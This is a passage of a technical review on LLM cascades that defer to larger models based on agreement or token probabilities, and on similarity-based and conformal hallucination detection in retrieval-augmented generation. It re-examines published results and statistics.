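$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{q - (1-q)\,m}{2}$$

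With $q = 0.5$ and $m = 0.1$, the AUROC is 0.725. A model that is wrong half the time is therefore a useful check, because there are many possible wrong answers and two models seldom give the same one. With $q = 0.06$, mT0-Large's accuracy on TriviaQA, the AUROC is 0.48, no better than chance.

Real models aren't independent. They tend to be right on the same easy questions, which makes agreement more informative than the formula implies. They also learn the same misconceptions from the web, which raises $m$ and makes agreement less informative.

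On TriviaQA, an ensemble of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B had an AUC-DF of 0.772 with ROUGE-L as the similarity score. Replacing the 3B model, which is right 51 percent of the time, with mT0-Large lowered it to 0.755. The drop was much larger when the ensemble relied on token probabilities. In that case, adding mT0-Large to the two larger models lowered the AUC-DF from 0.753–0.763 to 0.619–0.662.

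Token probabilities from different models aren't on the same scale, and a worse model can be more confident on average. After Soiffer and colleagues rescaled each model's confidence to the same mean and spread, the ensemble picked the weak model's answer about as often as a strong model's. Agreement scores avoid this problem because an answer that resembles neither of the others rarely wins.

### Why short answers are hard

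In TriviaQA, most answers are names or numbers of one to three tokens. Two such answers usually either match or have nothing in common, so with three models the highest agreement score is usually 1 if all three match, 0.5 if two match, and 0 if none do. A gate with only three possible scores can't rank questions finely. Embedding scores add intermediate values, but the similarity between "Paris" and "Lyon" is little help in judging whether either is right.

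Low accuracy makes tied agreement scores more common. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 3 1B answered 25, 30 and 21 percent of the questions correctly. If their successes were independent, at least two would be right on only 16 percent of the questions. On most others, the system gets three different answers with the same score, and if the budget doesn't allow deferral, it has to return one of them almost at random. Token probabilities give every answer a separate, graded score, even when no other answer agrees with it.

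Soiffer and colleagues checked whether the ensembles simply contain less knowledge than one bigger model. When deferring to Llama 3.1 8B, a single Llama 3.2 3B with a token-probability gate had an AUC-DF of 0.602, while the best ensemble of three models with about 1 billion parameters each reached only 0.504. A perfect chooser among the ensemble's three answers closed about half of the accuracy gap measured before any deferral, so the right answer was often present but agreement failed to find it.

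SQuAD answers are also short, but they appear in the passage, and several small models get 60 to 78 percent of the questions right. Two matching answers are therefore much more likely to be correct. Short answers are a problem mainly when the small models are also often wrong.

### BLEU, ROUGE, BLEURT and SBERT as gates

The appendix to *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* reports the AUC-DF of six similarity scores on the same ensembles. The table shows results for the best ensemble on each task. The quality metric was BLEURT for translations, ROUGE-L for summaries, and accuracy for the two question sets. The last two rows show the best token-probability gate on a single small model and random deferral from the best small model.

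| Signal | German to French | French to English | English to French | CNN/DailyMail | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.7045 | 0.7454 | 0.6944 | **0.2635** | 0.8333 | 0.7684 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.7054 | 0.7453 | 0.6931 | 0.2618 | 0.8325 | 0.7718 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.7051 | 0.7448 | 0.6936 | 0.2615 | 0.8253 | 0.7440 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.7048 | 0.7452 | 0.6932 | 0.2607 | 0.8330 | 0.7720 |
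| BLEURT | **0.7160** | **0.7470** | **0.7013** | 0.2584 | 0.8334 | 0.7653 |
| "SBERT" | 0.7059 | 0.7458 | 0.6938 | 0.2618 | **0.8353** | 0.7584 |
| Token probabilities | 0.7093 | 0.7454 | 0.6980 | 0.2607 | 0.8217 | **0.7741** |
| Random deferral | 0.7031 | 0.7438 | 0.6930 | 0.2580 | 0.8053 | 0.7303 |

On SQuAD, every agreement gate beat the token probabilities. The choice of similarity score made little difference, except for ROUGE-2, which can't match one-word answers because it compares pairs of words. ROUGE-2 was also the worst on TriviaQA.

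BLEURT had the highest AUC-DF on all three translation tasks with each of the ten ensembles. Soiffer and colleagues write that semantic similarity scores improve translation AUC-DF by 0.02 to 0.04 over BLEU and ROUGE, but their tables show smaller gains. BLEURT beat the best overlap score by 0.009 to 0.024 on German to French, 0.006 to 0.016 on English to French, and 0.001 to 0.004 on French to English. The gain reached 0.02 in only four of the 30 combinations of task and ensemble, and even against the worst overlap score it never exceeded 0.028. The claimed range is closer to BLEURT's lead in quality at a 40 percent budget, which was 0.012 to 0.032 on German to French.

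The model labeled "SBERT" beat the best overlap score by at most 0.007 on any translation task and sometimes did worse. It was a plain multilingual BERT, so the experiments are weak evidence about real SBERT models, which might do better. The experiments also didn't test BERTScore or entailment models, although entailment did best when Bouchard and Chauhan compared repeated answers from one model.

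Compressed versions of BLEURT, with 30 to 167 million parameters, made deferral worse than the standard 579-million-parameter version did on longer texts, but made no difference on SQuAD, where answers are short.

### When the gate and the grader are the same score

BLEURT's lead on translation comes from an experiment that used BLEURT to choose the output, decide whether to defer, and grade the result. Without the BLEURT row, the conclusion changes. In both translation directions into French, every other agreement gate did worse than the token probabilities. From French to English, BLEU tied with the token probabilities and "SBERT" beat them by 0.0004.

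The results for summaries depend on the grader in the same way. Under ROUGE-L, which measures shared words, BLEU came first at 0.2635. BLEURT came last at 0.2584, below the token-probability gate (0.2607) and barely above random deferral (0.2580). BLEURT was the worst of the six scores in seven of the eight ensembles tested on this task. Thus, for each kind of text, the gate that looks best is one that resembles the grader. Kovacs and colleagues found the same pattern in minimum Bayes risk decoding, where outputs chosen by one word-overlap score did well on other word-overlap scores, while outputs chosen by learned scores did poorly on them.

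BLEURT may still be a good gate for translation. Its scores agree with human ratings better than BLEU's do, so a BLEURT gate may catch bad translations that the other gates miss. But the experiment can't separate that ability from the advantage a BLEURT gate has when BLEURT also grades the output.

Soiffer and colleagues therefore repeated part of the comparison with graders that need no reference. CometKiwi-XL graded the French-to-English translations, and G-Eval, a method that prompts a GPT model to rate texts against fixed criteria, graded the summaries. The table gives quality at the 40 percent budget.

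| Task | Grader | Agreement cascade | Token-probability cascade | 70B model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | CometKiwi-XL | 0.748 | 0.747 | 0.747 |
| CNN/DailyMail | G-Eval | 3.99 | 3.99 | 4.10 |

The agreement cascade's advantage in quality was 0.001 on translation and zero on summaries, but it remained faster. For summaries at 98 percent of the large model's quality, it took 3.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.0 for the token-probability cascade. For translations at 99.75 percent, it took 522 milliseconds, compared with 621.

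The translation check is weak for two reasons. The 70B model scores no higher than the cascades, so a gate could gain almost nothing by deferring to it at the right times. CometKiwi is also a learned score like BLEURT and may share some of its preferences. In the experiment by Kovacs and colleagues, choosing translations by BLEURT raised a version of CometKiwi-XL from 68.2 to 69.4. Human ratings would settle the question, but the study's only human evaluation is its authors' reading of a small sample of summaries.

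That reading raises doubts about the summary results. On CNN/DailyMail, the 0.8-billion-parameter FLAN-T5-Large had a higher ROUGE-L score (0.296) than Llama 3.1 70B (0.267). It matched the clipped style of the reference summaries but made more factual errors than the large models. Soiffer and colleagues left it out of the main summary results because deferring from it to the supposedly better model would lower the score. On XLSum, another news summary dataset, no gate clearly improved on random deferral, which they partly blame on grading against a single, very abstract reference summary. The 0.003 differences between gates on CNN/DailyMail come from the same kind of grading, so they are poor evidence for choosing BLEU as the gate for summaries.

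### Whether the extra answers are worth their cost

AUC-DF compares gates at equal deferral rates, so it doesn't count the computation that the extra small models use. That computation could pay for more deferrals instead. If the extra models cost $c_{\text{extra}}$ per question and the large model costs $c_L$, a developer without them can defer an additional share $c_{\text{extra}}/c_L$ of the questions. Averaged over deferral rates, this raises quality by about that share of the gap between the large model's quality $Q_L$ and the small model's $Q_S$. The extra models are therefore worth running only if they raise AUC-DF by more than

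$$\frac{c_{\text{extra}}}{c_L}\,(Q_L - Q_S)$$

The best agreement ensemble fails this test on TriviaQA, with parameter count as a rough measure of compute. It adds Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B, and the two added models have 10.8 billion parameters together, about 15 percent as many as the large model. Because the large model is 15.4 points more accurate than the 8B model, the added models would have to raise AUC-DF by 0.024, but they lowered it by 0.002. The shortfall of 0.026 matches the actual gap in accuracy at the 40 percent budget, 0.776 against 0.750.

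On SQuAD, the gain from the extra models justifies their added compute. The best ensemble adds 8.4 billion parameters compared with mT0-Large alone, which would require a gain of 0.006, and the actual gain was 0.014. In the two-model experiment with Qwen, the gain roughly offsets the added compute. The 0.5-billion-parameter model uses 6.5 percent as much compute as the 7B model it helps to avoid, which requires a gain of about 0.005, and the actual gain was 0.0044. Agreement is thus most useful when the extra models are tiny compared with the large one and accurate enough to inform the decision.

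*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) paired a model of 0.6 billion parameters with one of 1.7 billion, and deferred to the larger model when two copies of the small one, one stored at lower numerical precision, disagreed. Running the second copy took 0.76 units of compute, more than the 0.64 units needed to send 20 percent of the questions to the larger model. Accuracy was 54.7 percent, compared with 53.0 percent for random selection. At equal total compute, ranking questions by the entropy of the small model's own probabilities, which requires no extra pass, did better than using disagreement.

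*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) excludes signals that need additional generated answers, because they add to the cost that a cascade is supposed to reduce. It tests nine scores computed from the answer at hand, five from token probabilities and four learned, with eight models and five question sets. Cascades of two models beat the best single model at the same cost by 2.1 to 8.2 points. Developers can therefore get a sizable gain without comparing answers, and a rule that defers based on agreement has to improve on that. Using three or more models in sequence didn't help in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

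Soiffer and colleagues argue that the added cost can be justified because the extra answers also improve the output, as they did on SQuAD. Bouchard didn't test this, but his results show that the right comparison is a well-tuned cascade of two models, not the large model alone.

Waiting time depends on whether the small models run in parallel. The French-to-English ensemble's two larger members take about 516 and 499 milliseconds. Together they take 516 milliseconds in parallel but 1,015 one after the other, which is 77 percent of the 70B model's 1,319, before counting the third model or any deferral. The 70B model ran on four graphics processors and each small model on one, so the ensemble saves more processor time than waiting time.

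### Difficulty and the value of deferring

Small models disagree on hard questions, and the large model tends to fail on those too. A signal that tracks difficulty can therefore predict the small model's mistakes very well but still send the large model many questions it also gets wrong.

Bouchard derives how much this costs. Let $\pi_S$ and $\pi_L$ be the accuracies of the small and large models. Let $A_S$ be the AUROC of the signal for the small model's correctness and $A_L$ the AUROC of the same signal for the large model's correctness. Averaged over all deferral rates, the gain in accuracy over random deferral is

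$$\pi_S(1-\pi_S)\left(A_S - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \pi_L(1-\pi_L)\left(A_L - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The second term is the penalty for predicting the large model's mistakes as well. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) provides numbers for it. A Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters answered each of 250 school mathematics problems ten times, and a variant of semantic entropy was used to decide when to call a 12-billion-parameter version. The small model was right 37.2 percent of the time and the large model 48.4 percent. The signal predicted their mistakes with AUROCs of 0.871 and 0.639 respectively. The formula gives a gain of 0.087 − 0.035 = 0.052, or 5.2 points, which is about the same as the measured lead over random deferral, averaged over deferral rates. Shared difficulty removed two fifths of the 8.7 points that the first term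 alone would have given.

Pishehvar and colleagues name the work of Soiffer and colleagues as the closest to theirs, and they add a control that it lacks by checking whether the agreement signal beats a score of how hard the question looks. On the school problems it did, with an AUROC of 0.871 against 0.649 for the number of steps in the reference solution. On artificial arithmetic it did not do so consistently. Semantic entropy, computed from ten answers per question, reached 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, while multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations, both of which a simple text search can count, reached 0.839 and 0.830.

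They also recommend working out how much a perfect gate could gain before testing a real one. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, neither model knew most of the answers, so deferring couldn't help. French-to-English translation with Llama 3.1 70B has a similar problem, because the best small model scores 0.741 and the large one 0.747.

A different remedy is to predict disagreement with the large model itself. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, score a question by how often the strong model would contradict the weak model's answer, minus how often the strong model contradicts itself:

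$$S = \Pr(Y_s \neq y_w) - \Pr(Y_s \neq Y_s')$$

Here $y_w$ is the weak model's answer, and $Y_s$ and $Y_s'$ are two independent answers from the strong model. Suppose the strong model contradicts the weak one 80 percent of the time on each of two questions, but contradicts itself 10 percent of the time on the first and 70 percent on the second. Subtracting the self-contradiction rate gives scores of 0.7 and 0.1. The strong model probably has a better answer to the first question and is guessing on the second. Small models could disagree equally on both questions, in which case an agreement gate would treat the two alike.

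Asking the strong model twice about every question would cancel the savings, so Noorani and colleagues collect its answers in advance for a set of training questions and train two small predictors on them. In use, the gate needs only the question and the weak model's answer. Training requires no human labels, but the predictors are specific to the pair of models, so the method loses the main convenience of agreement, which is that it works without training. The score also relies on the strong model being a good stand-in for the truth. In a test on multi-step tool use where the strong model often failed, subtracting the strong model's self-contradiction made no significant difference.

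Checking for agreement among several models can also miss an error they all share, just as one model can repeat its own mistake. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read the first model's answer and measure how low a probability it assigns to the words. This can expose a confident mistake by the first model, provided that the second model hasn't learned the same mistake. The method uses no similarity score, and having the second model read an answer usually takes less compute than having it write its own.

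### Code and creative writing

Soiffer and colleagues expected similarity to fail on code but didn't test it. A broken program can resemble a working one, and two correct programs can share almost no text. Noorani and colleagues later found support for this concern when they compared their gate with the agreement among eight answers from one weak model. Agreement did nearly as well as the gate on mathematics problems, where a program can compare the final numbers, but fell behind on database queries and programming tasks, where equivalent answers are hard to group by their text. To build their own training data for these tasks, they ran the queries or test cases and compared the results instead of the text. A cascade for code could also run the small models' outputs and measure agreement as the share that give the same result.

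Creative writing has no such test, and choosing by agreement favors bland texts. Soiffer and colleagues suggest that agreement might still catch a text that is incoherent or off topic. That use would need a low threshold and a different rule for picking the output, such as always returning the best small model's text unless it differs greatly from all the others.

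## Checking an answer by its similarity to the source document

Agreement gates need several answers to the same question. Many systems look up documents before they answer, so they can compare an answer with those documents instead. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages related to the question, and the language model answers from them. Researchers call the answer faithful if the passages support it.

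A gate can estimate this support by similarity. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) gives a common formula. It splits the answer into sentences $a_1, \dots, a_k$ and the source into sentences $c_1, \dots, c_n$, finds the closest source sentence for each answer sentence, and averages the similarities:

$$G = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_{j}\, \cos(a_i, c_j)$$

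Suppose four sentences of an answer score 0.9 and a fifth, which the model invented, scores 0.5. Then $G$ is 0.82, and a gate with a threshold of 0.8 accepts the answer. Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average would fix this case. It wouldn't help if the invented sentence also scored 0.9, and the main issue for this kind of gate is how often that happens.

### Setting a threshold from known hallucinations

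Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested source similarity with a stricter method than most studies use. The method averages three scores that each rise as an answer looks less supported. The first is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the closest source sentence. The second is 1 minus an entailment model's probability that the source implies the answer. The third is the share of the answer's content words that have little overlap with the source.

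Sinha then chose the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns any score into a rule with a guaranteed detection rate. It needs $n$ answers that people already know to be hallucinations. If a developer is willing to miss a share $\alpha$ of hallucinations, the steps are:

1. Compute the score of each known hallucination and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Calculate $k = \alpha(n+1)$, rounded down.
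3. Use the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold, and flag every new answer that scores at least that much.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If a new hallucination is of the same kind as the $n$ known ones, it is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. The gate misses it only if it lands in one of the lowest $k$ places, which happens with probability $k/(n+1) \le \alpha$.

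With 19 known hallucinations and a detection target of 95 percent, $k$ is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. Suppose the three lowest scores are 0.08, 0.31 and 0.34, and ten faithful answers score 0.04, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25 and 0.28. With a threshold of 0.08, the gate flags nine of the faithful answers. At a target of 90 percent, $k$ is 2, the threshold rises to 0.31, and the gate flags none of them. The score's AUROC is 0.95 in either case, so a single low-scoring hallucination can make the gate flag most faithful answers at the stricter target even when the score separates nearly all pairs of hallucinated and faithful answers.

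The guarantee holds only on average over many possible sets of known hallucinations, so a gate calibrated on a small set can fall well short of the target. With 19 known hallucinations, there is about a 14 percent chance ($0.9^{19}$) that the gate's true detection rate is below 90 percent. With 600, the rate is typically within a percentage point of the target. Sinha describes a stronger guarantee, in which each chosen threshold meets the target with high probability, but this procedure doesn't provide it. (The first version of the paper rounds $k$ up instead of down, which hardly matters with 600 examples.) This procedure's guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, since a gate that flags 95 percent of answers at random catches 95 percent of hallucinations too.

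### False alarms on four datasets

Sinha applied the method to four datasets with a target of 95 percent. The last column is the share of faithful answers that the gate flagged.

| Dataset | Where the wrong answers come from | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Sinha swapped in an answer from another document | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote them on request | 100% |
| RAGTruth | GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral made them unprompted | 88% |
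| WikiBio | GPT-3 made them unprompted in biographies | 50% |

A gate that caught 95 percent of hallucinations by flagging answers at random would also flag about 95 percent of faithful answers. Compared with that, the similarity score was slightly useful on RAGTruth and harmful on HaluEval. On HaluEval, the gate caught 94.5 percent of the hallucinations but flagged every faithful answer, so every answer it accepted was wrong. If 30 of 100 RAGTruth answers contained a hallucination, the gate would accept about 10, of which 1 or 2 would be wrong. The answers users received would be wrong half as often as without the gate, but users would get an answer only one time in ten.

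This can happen even with a decent detector, such as the entailment score. On HaluEval, faithful answers had an average entailment probability of 0.93 and hallucinated ones 0.42, and the AUROC was 0.81. Most hallucinated answers scored close to 0 or 1. To catch 95 percent of the hallucinated answers, the gate had to flag everything below about 0.999, which included virtually all faithful answers. The hallucinations that scored near 1 have the same effect as the single 0.08 in the example above.

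Sinha compared the scores with an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, which labeled 200 HaluEval answers "faithful" or "hallucination". The judge flagged 7 percent of the faithful answers, and Sinha concludes that reasoning can detect the errors. But the judge caught only 67 percent of the hallucinations, so it also missed the 95 percent target. The fair comparison is with embedding-based scores set to catch the same share of hallucinations. Those scores flagged about 78 percent of the faithful answers, which is worse than random flagging and far worse than the judge.

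One version of the paper makes this comparison unclear by listing the judge's 7 percent false alarm rate in a column for 95 percent detection, next to an AUROC of 0.94. A judge that gives only two verdicts, with 67 percent detection and 7 percent false alarms, has an AUROC of (1 + 0.67 − 0.07)/2 = 0.80.

The entailment model also looks better at a less demanding target. If all its scores were 0 or 1, the averages above would mean that a gate flagging the zeros catches 58 percent of hallucinations with 7 percent false alarms, close to the judge's result. The actual scores are slightly less extreme, but their spread is nearly as large. Sinha also reports an ensemble of entailment models with a false alarm rate of 57 percent, so entailment fails less completely than embeddings do. The headline figure of 100 percent reflects the demanding target as well as the quality of the scores.

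### How much the study can bear

One independent researcher conducted the study, and two of its three results on model-written errors are based on few texts. The 88 percent figure for RAGTruth represents 57 of 65 faithful answers, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 77 to 95 percent. Sinha used about 300 answers from *RAGTruth* (2024), which contains nearly 18,000, all marked word by word by human annotators.

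The evidence from WikiBio is weaker still. Sinha counts hallucinations in 92 percent of its 238 passages, which GPT-3 wrote for the SelfCheckGPT experiments, so only about 19 are faithful. If 40 percent of the faithful texts went into the test, as in Sinha's usual split, the 50 percent false alarm rate would be 4 texts out of 8, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 78 percent. The average WikiBio scores, 0.162 for hallucinated texts and 0.066 for faithful ones, are in the expected order, although Sinha describes the scores as reversed.

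HaluEval is a large dataset, but its wrong answers aren't typical of the mistakes a model makes when it tries to be right. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and a relevant passage, and asked for a plausible but false answer. In their example, the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the wrong one is "U.S. Highway 70". ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers to each question and then picked the more plausible one, meaning the one closer to the truth. Li and colleagues wanted a hard test, so they selected for the kind of error that similarity scores miss. Both these errors and the swapped answers are artificial, although Sinha calls HaluEval's errors real and only the swapped answers synthetic. HaluEval's filter was designed to make errors unusually hard to detect, whereas swapping makes them unusually easy.

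Sinha's similarity measure may itself cause false alarms. It compares the embedding of the whole answer with the embeddings of single source sentences, so a faithful summary that draws on ten sentences may not be close to any of them. The sentence-by-sentence formula at the start of this section avoids this problem.

The cost figures are unreliable too. Sinha calls the higher price of an LLM judge a "safety tax". One version of the paper puts the judge at $15 per 1,000 answers and the three scores together at $0.10, but another version also gives $0.10 for the judge. The difference in waiting time is clearer, with the judge taking 1.8 seconds and the scores 12 milliseconds.

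### Errors in the right vocabulary

A second study with HaluEval reached nearly the opposite result. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, computed the cosine between each answer and its question, without the source, and got an AUROC of 0.941 on 10,000 examples. Marín also tested a score that does use the source. With $\theta$ for the angle between two embeddings, $r$ the answer, $q$ the question and $c$ the source,

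$$\text{SGI} = \frac{\theta(r, q)}{\theta(r, c)}$$

The score divides the answer's angle from the question by its angle from the source, so an answer 60 degrees from the question and 50 degrees from the source scores 1.2. A score above 1 means the answer is closer to the source than to the question. Faithful answers averaged 1.18 and hallucinated ones 0.91, and the average AUROC over five embedding models was 0.805. This is good separation on average, but it doesn't rule out Sinha's false alarms at a 95 percent target.

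Marín doesn't take the 0.941 as evidence that embeddings work well. Text that a model writes under instructions to be wrong probably carries traces of those instructions, and a score can detect the traces instead of the error. Length may be one of them. *The Illusion of Progress* shows that hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer than correct ones. The prompt allowed about five extra words, which is a big difference when the right answer is the single word "Conservative". HaluEval is therefore poor evidence for or against embeddings.

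To get more natural errors, Marín had one non-expert answer 212 questions from memory, on subjects such as medicine, finance, law and programming, and paired each wrong answer with a correct one of similar length. The correct answer was closer to the question in 69 to 78 percent of the pairs, depending on the embedding model, compared with 88 to 97 percent on HaluEval. An entailment model scored 57.5 percent, where chance is 50 percent. These rates come from choosing between a right and a wrong answer to the same question. A gate has a harder task because it sees only one answer.

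Embeddings barely detect errors in answers that use the expected terms and form. Asked about the tax rules for a Roth IRA, an American retirement account, the writer invented a flat 15 percent tax on withdrawals but used the proper financial terms. Asked what GROUP BY does in the database language SQL, the writer described splitting a query across machines, in the usual form of a technical explanation. Embeddings did better on a question about the gene-editing tool CRISPR, where the writer described the repair of misfolded proteins, using words from another part of biology. Detection was 57 percent in fields where answers follow a fixed template and 88 percent in fields where they explain how something works.

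Marín attributes this to training, which pulls together the embeddings of texts that share words and topic, whether or not they are true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" fit the question about Australia's capital equally well. In TruthfulQA, false answers were even closer to the questions than true ones, with an AUROC of 0.365 for cosine similarity and 0.311 for entailment, because the true answers tend to be longer and more hedged. Comparing an answer with its source document is of limited help with this kind of error. If the warranty in a product manual is two years and a support bot writes three, the two sentences differ in one word, so their similarity score can still be high.

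The human-written set comes from one English speaker, and most of its nine subjects have fewer than 25 questions, so the percentages are rough. The pattern is more credible because it agrees with the results on negation and wrong dates.

### Whether better models make harder errors

Sinha argues that the problem grows as models improve, because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains modern models on human preferences, and people prefer confident, coherent text. The errors that remain would then be the most convincing ones. The false alarm rates seem to fit this argument, at 50 percent for GPT-3, which predates most of this training, and 100 percent for ChatGPT. But the two datasets also differ in how the errors arose, how long the texts are and how many faithful texts there were, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the model.

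A better test is to have several models answer the same questions. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) used all 5,767 answers in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, which came from six models. An embedding model converted each answer sentence and each passage into a vector, and a sentence counted as supported if its cosine similarity to any passage was at least 0.4. On the 875 test answers, the share of supported sentences had an AUROC of 0.589. A classifier that combined this share with four related measures had an AUROC of 0.556.

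For each model, Shen also calculated how much higher faithful answers scored than hallucinated ones on a combination of these measures. A negative difference means the hallucinated answers looked better supported.

| Model | Answers with a hallucination | Difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.2% | +0.016 | 0.493 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.2% | +0.029 | 0.536 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.4% | +0.007 | 0.528 |
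| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | −0.010 | 0.505 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.1% | −0.008 | 0.244 |
| GPT-4 | 4.4% | −0.038 | 0.456 |

The two strongest models have negative differences, as expected from Sinha's argument. In one case, GPT-4's advice on cleaning a laptop keyboard included unsupported content but followed the wording of the passages so closely that it got a perfect score. Llama-2-13B mentioned a SIM card in an answer when the passages did not, and the score detected this error.

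The rest of the table fits the argument less well. The result is also reversed for Mistral-7B, although it hallucinated as often as Llama-2-13B. At the hallucination rates in the table, the test set would contain only about 6 hallucinated answers from GPT-4 and 11 from GPT-3.5, so a few unusual cases could produce the reversal. In Marín's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much newer model, wrote plausible false answers to the same 212 questions. Embeddings picked out the correct answer in 73 to 76 percent of pairs, about as often as with the human-written errors. Those answers were also written on request, so they are weak evidence about the model's spontaneous mistakes.

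The evidence that better models make errors that are harder to detect is therefore suggestive at best. There is stronger evidence that similarity to the retrieved passages hardly separates correct answers from incorrect ones for any of these six models. Shen's fixed cut-off of 0.4 is crude and a finer score might do somewhat better, but an AUROC of 0.59 is only a little above chance.

A gate is also less useful with a better model. In Shen's data, more than 95 percent of GPT-4's answers were free of hallucinations without any gate. Blocking most of those answers to catch the few with hallucinations would make the system worse for nearly every use.

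### Detectors that do better on the same collection

Other methods can detect the errors in RAGTruth. *SIRIN* (2026), which describes a set of tools for finding unsupported content, compares detectors on RAGTruth's three tasks and reports AUROCs for whole answers.

| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Descriptions of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | 0.816 | 0.630 | 0.490 |
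| Qwen3-4B, prompted only | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, prompted only | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 |

DeBERTa, the type of network behind Sinha's entailment score, did well on questions but no better than chance on descriptions of data. The LLM judges did better overall, which supports Sinha's conclusion that the task is solvable. The best detector, however, was a 4-billion-parameter language model trained on labeled examples, small enough for a developer to run without paying for an API. A reliable check may cost much less than Sinha's safety tax implies if the developer has labeled answers to train on.

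Entailment does carry some information when checked one sentence at a time. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026), the average probability that the best-matching passage implied a RAGTruth sentence was 0.578 for supported sentences and 0.264 for unsupported ones. The gap is large, but 0.578 is low for sentences that people marked as supported, so a strict threshold would flag many of them.

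Sinha suggests a combined system in which similarity scores that take little compute screen the answers and an LLM judge checks the uncertain ones. In the experiment with swapped answers, low similarity identified answers about the wrong subject, so an embedding check can reject those without calling the judge. The judge should still check every answer that passes, including the most similar ones, because high similarity doesn't prove faithfulness and errors in those answers are the hardest to notice.

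### A guarantee on the accepted answers

Sinha's guarantee concerns the share of hallucinations caught, but someone who relies on the accepted answers cares more about what share of those answers are wrong. Dong and Shinnou (2026) control that rate directly in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, using a method called CIC that works with any score.

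The developer first collects answers that are marked right or wrong. For each candidate threshold $t$, CIC counts the answers the gate would accept, $n(t)$, and the wrong ones among them, $w(t)$. The observed error rate may be low by luck, so CIC adds a safety margin that shrinks as the number of accepted answers grows:

$$B(t) = \frac{w(t)}{n(t)} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2\,n(t)}}$$

The true error rate at a given threshold $t$ is at most $B(t)$ with probability at least $1 - \gamma$. CIC picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping $B(t)$ at or below the target error rate.

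Suppose the target is at most 10 percent wrong answers and $\gamma$ is 0.05. If a threshold accepts 200 answers and 10 are wrong, $B$ is 0.05 + 0.087 = 0.137, which is too high. With 1,000 accepted answers and 50 wrong, the observed error rate is the same, but $B$ is 0.05 + 0.039 = 0.089, so the threshold qualifies. Now suppose the model is wrong 24 percent of the time and the score is unrelated to correctness. About 24 percent of the accepted answers are then wrong at every threshold, and collecting more data doesn't help, so no threshold qualifies under CIC. Sinha's method would still return a threshold, and its guarantee would still hold, but the gate would flag about 95 percent of the right answers.

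Dong and Shinnou tested CIC with semantic entropy, computed from ten answers per question, and a usually tighter version of the margin. The table shows results on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, with a target of 10 percent. They repeated each test with 100 random splits of the data.

| Model | Wrong without a gate | Questions answered with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 86.5% |
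| OpenChat-3.5 | 18.2% | 83.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 13.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 41.0% | no threshold in 66 of 100 splits |

All five rows have the same target error rate, but the gate for Vicuna-13B would leave seven of every eight questions unanswered. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, a 2026 study of RAG systems, makes the related point that such filtering can remove hallucinations but can't make a response more accurate or useful.

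The experiments are also slightly less strict than the theorem behind them. Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one will qualify by chance, so the theorem requires a larger margin when there are many candidates. Dong and Shinnou omitted this correction, reasoning that the error rate changes fairly steadily with the threshold. The effect was small in most cases. But for Vicuna-13B with a target of 5 percent, CIC found a threshold in only 14 of 100 splits, and in those 14 an average of 5.5 percent of the accepted answers were wrong. A threshold found in only a few splits is more likely to have qualified by chance.

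The labels also limit the guarantee. For TriviaQA, where models answer in free text, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6. The guarantee there covers the share of accepted answers below that threshold, which may differ from the share that are false.
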